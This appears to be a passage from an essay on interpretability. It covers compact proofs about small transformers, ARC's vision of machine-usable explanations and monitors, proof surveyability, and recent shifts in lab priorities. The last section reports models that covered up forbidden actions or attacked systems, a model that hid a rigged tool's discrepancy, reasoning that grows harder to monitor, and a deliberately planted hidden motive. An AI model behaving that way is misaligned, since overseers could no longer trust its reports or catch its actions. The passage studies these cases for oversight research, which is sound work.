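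A description can pass this test without being executable by hand at all. A person can read every word of it but can't turn it into a vector of thousands of numbers, and it describes what one layer holds at one moment, with no steps to carry out.

### Proofs about a network

A compact proof gives a guarantee about a model's performance rather than a score. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' method is easy to explain. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, then copies what it attends to. A person who just picks the largest number needs three comparisons.

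The researchers wanted to prove, for each network, a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible lists. One way is to run the network on every list, which requires no explanation. A shorter proof uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain simple lists, containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied lists built from the same numbers. The shortest proofs use the rest of the explanation to avoid checking even the simple lists one by one. Where these proofs skip a calculation, they assume the value least favorable to the network's accuracy.

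| What the proof checks | Operations | By hand, at ten seconds each | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every list | 141 trillion | 45 million years | 99.92% |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 11 years | 95.31% |
| Worst cases derived from the explanation | 2 million | 8 months | 70.2% |

The guarantee drops because the explanation leaves out small effects. Suppose the list contains one 9 and three 8s. With average values for these networks, the 9 receives 53 per cent of the attention and its score is about 1.5 higher than the score for 8. If the other three numbers are 7s, the 9 receives 80 per cent and its score is about 13 higher. The last number in the list also affects the scores directly, typically by about 2.5, which in the worst case could overturn the smaller lead. Although the networks almost never make a mistake, a proof that doesn't check the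 combination has to count the first list as a possible one.

When Gross and colleagues approximated several weight matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network. This is a serious obstacle for larger models, where errors can combine across many more layers.

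The method solves the problem of weights that count as their own explanation. Running the network on every list uses the weights as the explanation, which makes the proof long. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs partly because they reward simplicity as well as accuracy and work for any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. Gross and colleagues also obtained better guarantees, at equal proof length, for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. But the theorem covers only how often the network is right, not whether it finds the largest number by attending to it.

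### Explanations that nobody reads

None of these procedures requires a person to be able to read the explanation.

| Procedure | Must it be exact? | Must it match internal steps? | Must it be readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction | No, agreement is a percentage | Only in their effect on the output | No |
| Causal scrubbing | No, damage is a matter of degree | Only in their effect on the output | No |
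| Axiomatic tests | Within a stated error rate | Yes, after every piece | Yes, but no axiom tests it |
| Scoring descriptions | No | No | Not for the score |
| Compact proofs | No, but the guarantee must hold for the real weights | No, though a closer match helps | No |

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which released AlgZoo and funded the work of Gross and colleagues, want a mathematical form of explanation that computers can find and use, whether or not people can understand it. A complete explanation of a large network might be about as big as the network, so nobody could read it. But a computer could still use it to estimate, for example, how often a model will do something disastrous that is too rare to show up in testing. It could also compare a new case with the explanation of the model's normal behaviour, and raise an alarm if the model reached an ordinary-looking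 answer in an unusual way.

ARC's researchers also accept arguments that fall short of proof. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu propose treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Suppose 1,000 small errors are each either +1 or −1. A proof has to allow for a total of 1,000, but if the errors are unrelated, the total is typically about 32. Gross and colleagues suggest estimates of this kind as a possible way around their compounding errors. But an estimate can be wrong if the errors turn out to be related, and a model's dangerous behaviour might depend on just such a relationship.

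Critics can object that somebody still has to judge what the computer has explained. An estimate of how often a model will cause a disaster is only as good as the definition of "disaster" used to calculate it. A defender of ARC can reply that people only need to read the definition, which may be short even if the explanation is enormous. That reply works for a task like finding the largest of four numbers, but it works less well for "the model deceives its user", which nobody has defined in terms a computer could apply to every conversation. The alarm doesn't need such a definition, because it responds to an unusual cause instead of a bad outcome. But an unusual cause may be harmless, and a person deciding how to respond to the alarm will want a reason they can understand.

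### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians had a similar dispute about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to well over a thousand cases and checking them with more than a thousand hours of computer time.

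In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that it is correct. Nobody could do that with the computer's part. Tymoczko concluded that people believed the theorem partly because of an experiment, which consisted of running a machine they had reason to trust. He compared this to a community of mathematicians who accept a result because a genius called Simon vouches for it. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof and not part of what makes it one, so a computer changes only the method of checking.

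The classification of finite simple groups makes Tymoczko's standard hard to maintain even for proofs by people. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians proved that the list of finite simple groups is complete, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Reading them would take 2,500 hours even at a very optimistic ten minutes a page.

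In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days. A person who spent ten seconds on each line would need more than 13 years without a break. The new proof is therefore even harder for a person to read and check in full than the old one, but it is more reliable. Most of the mistakes it uncovered in the published articles were minor, such as typing errors and missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes one case in which the published argument for a major step had a problem,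 and the new proof takes a different route.

Readers can trust such a proof without surveying it because Lean's kernel, a small program, checks the steps. People must still check that the formal statement means what they think it means, which for the classification requires reading a list of families and 26 exceptional groups. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, recommends running a set of tests before drawing conclusions from Lean code written by an AI.

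This is an encouraging precedent for ARC, since it shows that people can rely on an argument far too long for anyone to read. But the argument has to end in an exact statement, and many claims about networks aren't exact. "This network finds the largest of four numbers on at least 95 per cent of lists" is a theorem, but "These heads detect repeated names" can't be one until someone specifies which inputs count, what activity counts as detection and how much error is acceptable.

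Those choices can determine whether an explanation passes. Palumbo and colleagues also applied their axioms to Nanda and colleagues' account of how a network does modular addition. The account's intermediate results are continuous quantities, so the researchers needed a rule for when two values count as equal. When they treated values as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed, the account matched the network perfectly. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the account's second step failed completely. A computer can carry out either comparison correctly, but it can't determine which one expresses the claim that the network adds this way.

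Besides certainty, mathematicians want a proof to show them why a theorem is true. Many disliked the proof of the four-colour theorem because going through cases gave them no idea why four colours are enough. The Lean version of the classification settles whether the list is complete, but a reader who wants to know why still has to read the mathematicians' articles. An interpretability researcher's main goal is usually this kind of understanding.

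### Anthropic's change of priorities

Some of the largest interpretability teams have stopped making complete accounts of how models work their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic. The team there used to focus mainly on breaking models down into understandable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

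Part of the reason is that models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers who read only what a model writes may miss more of what leads to its actions. Developers also have to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and they can't wait for a full account of the network first.

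Translating a model's internal activity into text can help researchers decide where to look. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activity suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this. Nobody could calculate the model's next answer from these descriptions.

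Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results on a harder task. Researchers had trained a model to have a hidden motive that explained dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and an automated auditor had to discover the motive. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had the text descriptions, and in less than 3 per cent when it had only other tools.

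Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on tools that turn model activity into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Readers can easily catch false claims about the input by checking the original text, but false claims about a model's reasoning are much harder to catch because there is no original to check them against. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes that recur across tokens, and confirming a finding with an independent method before fully trusting it.
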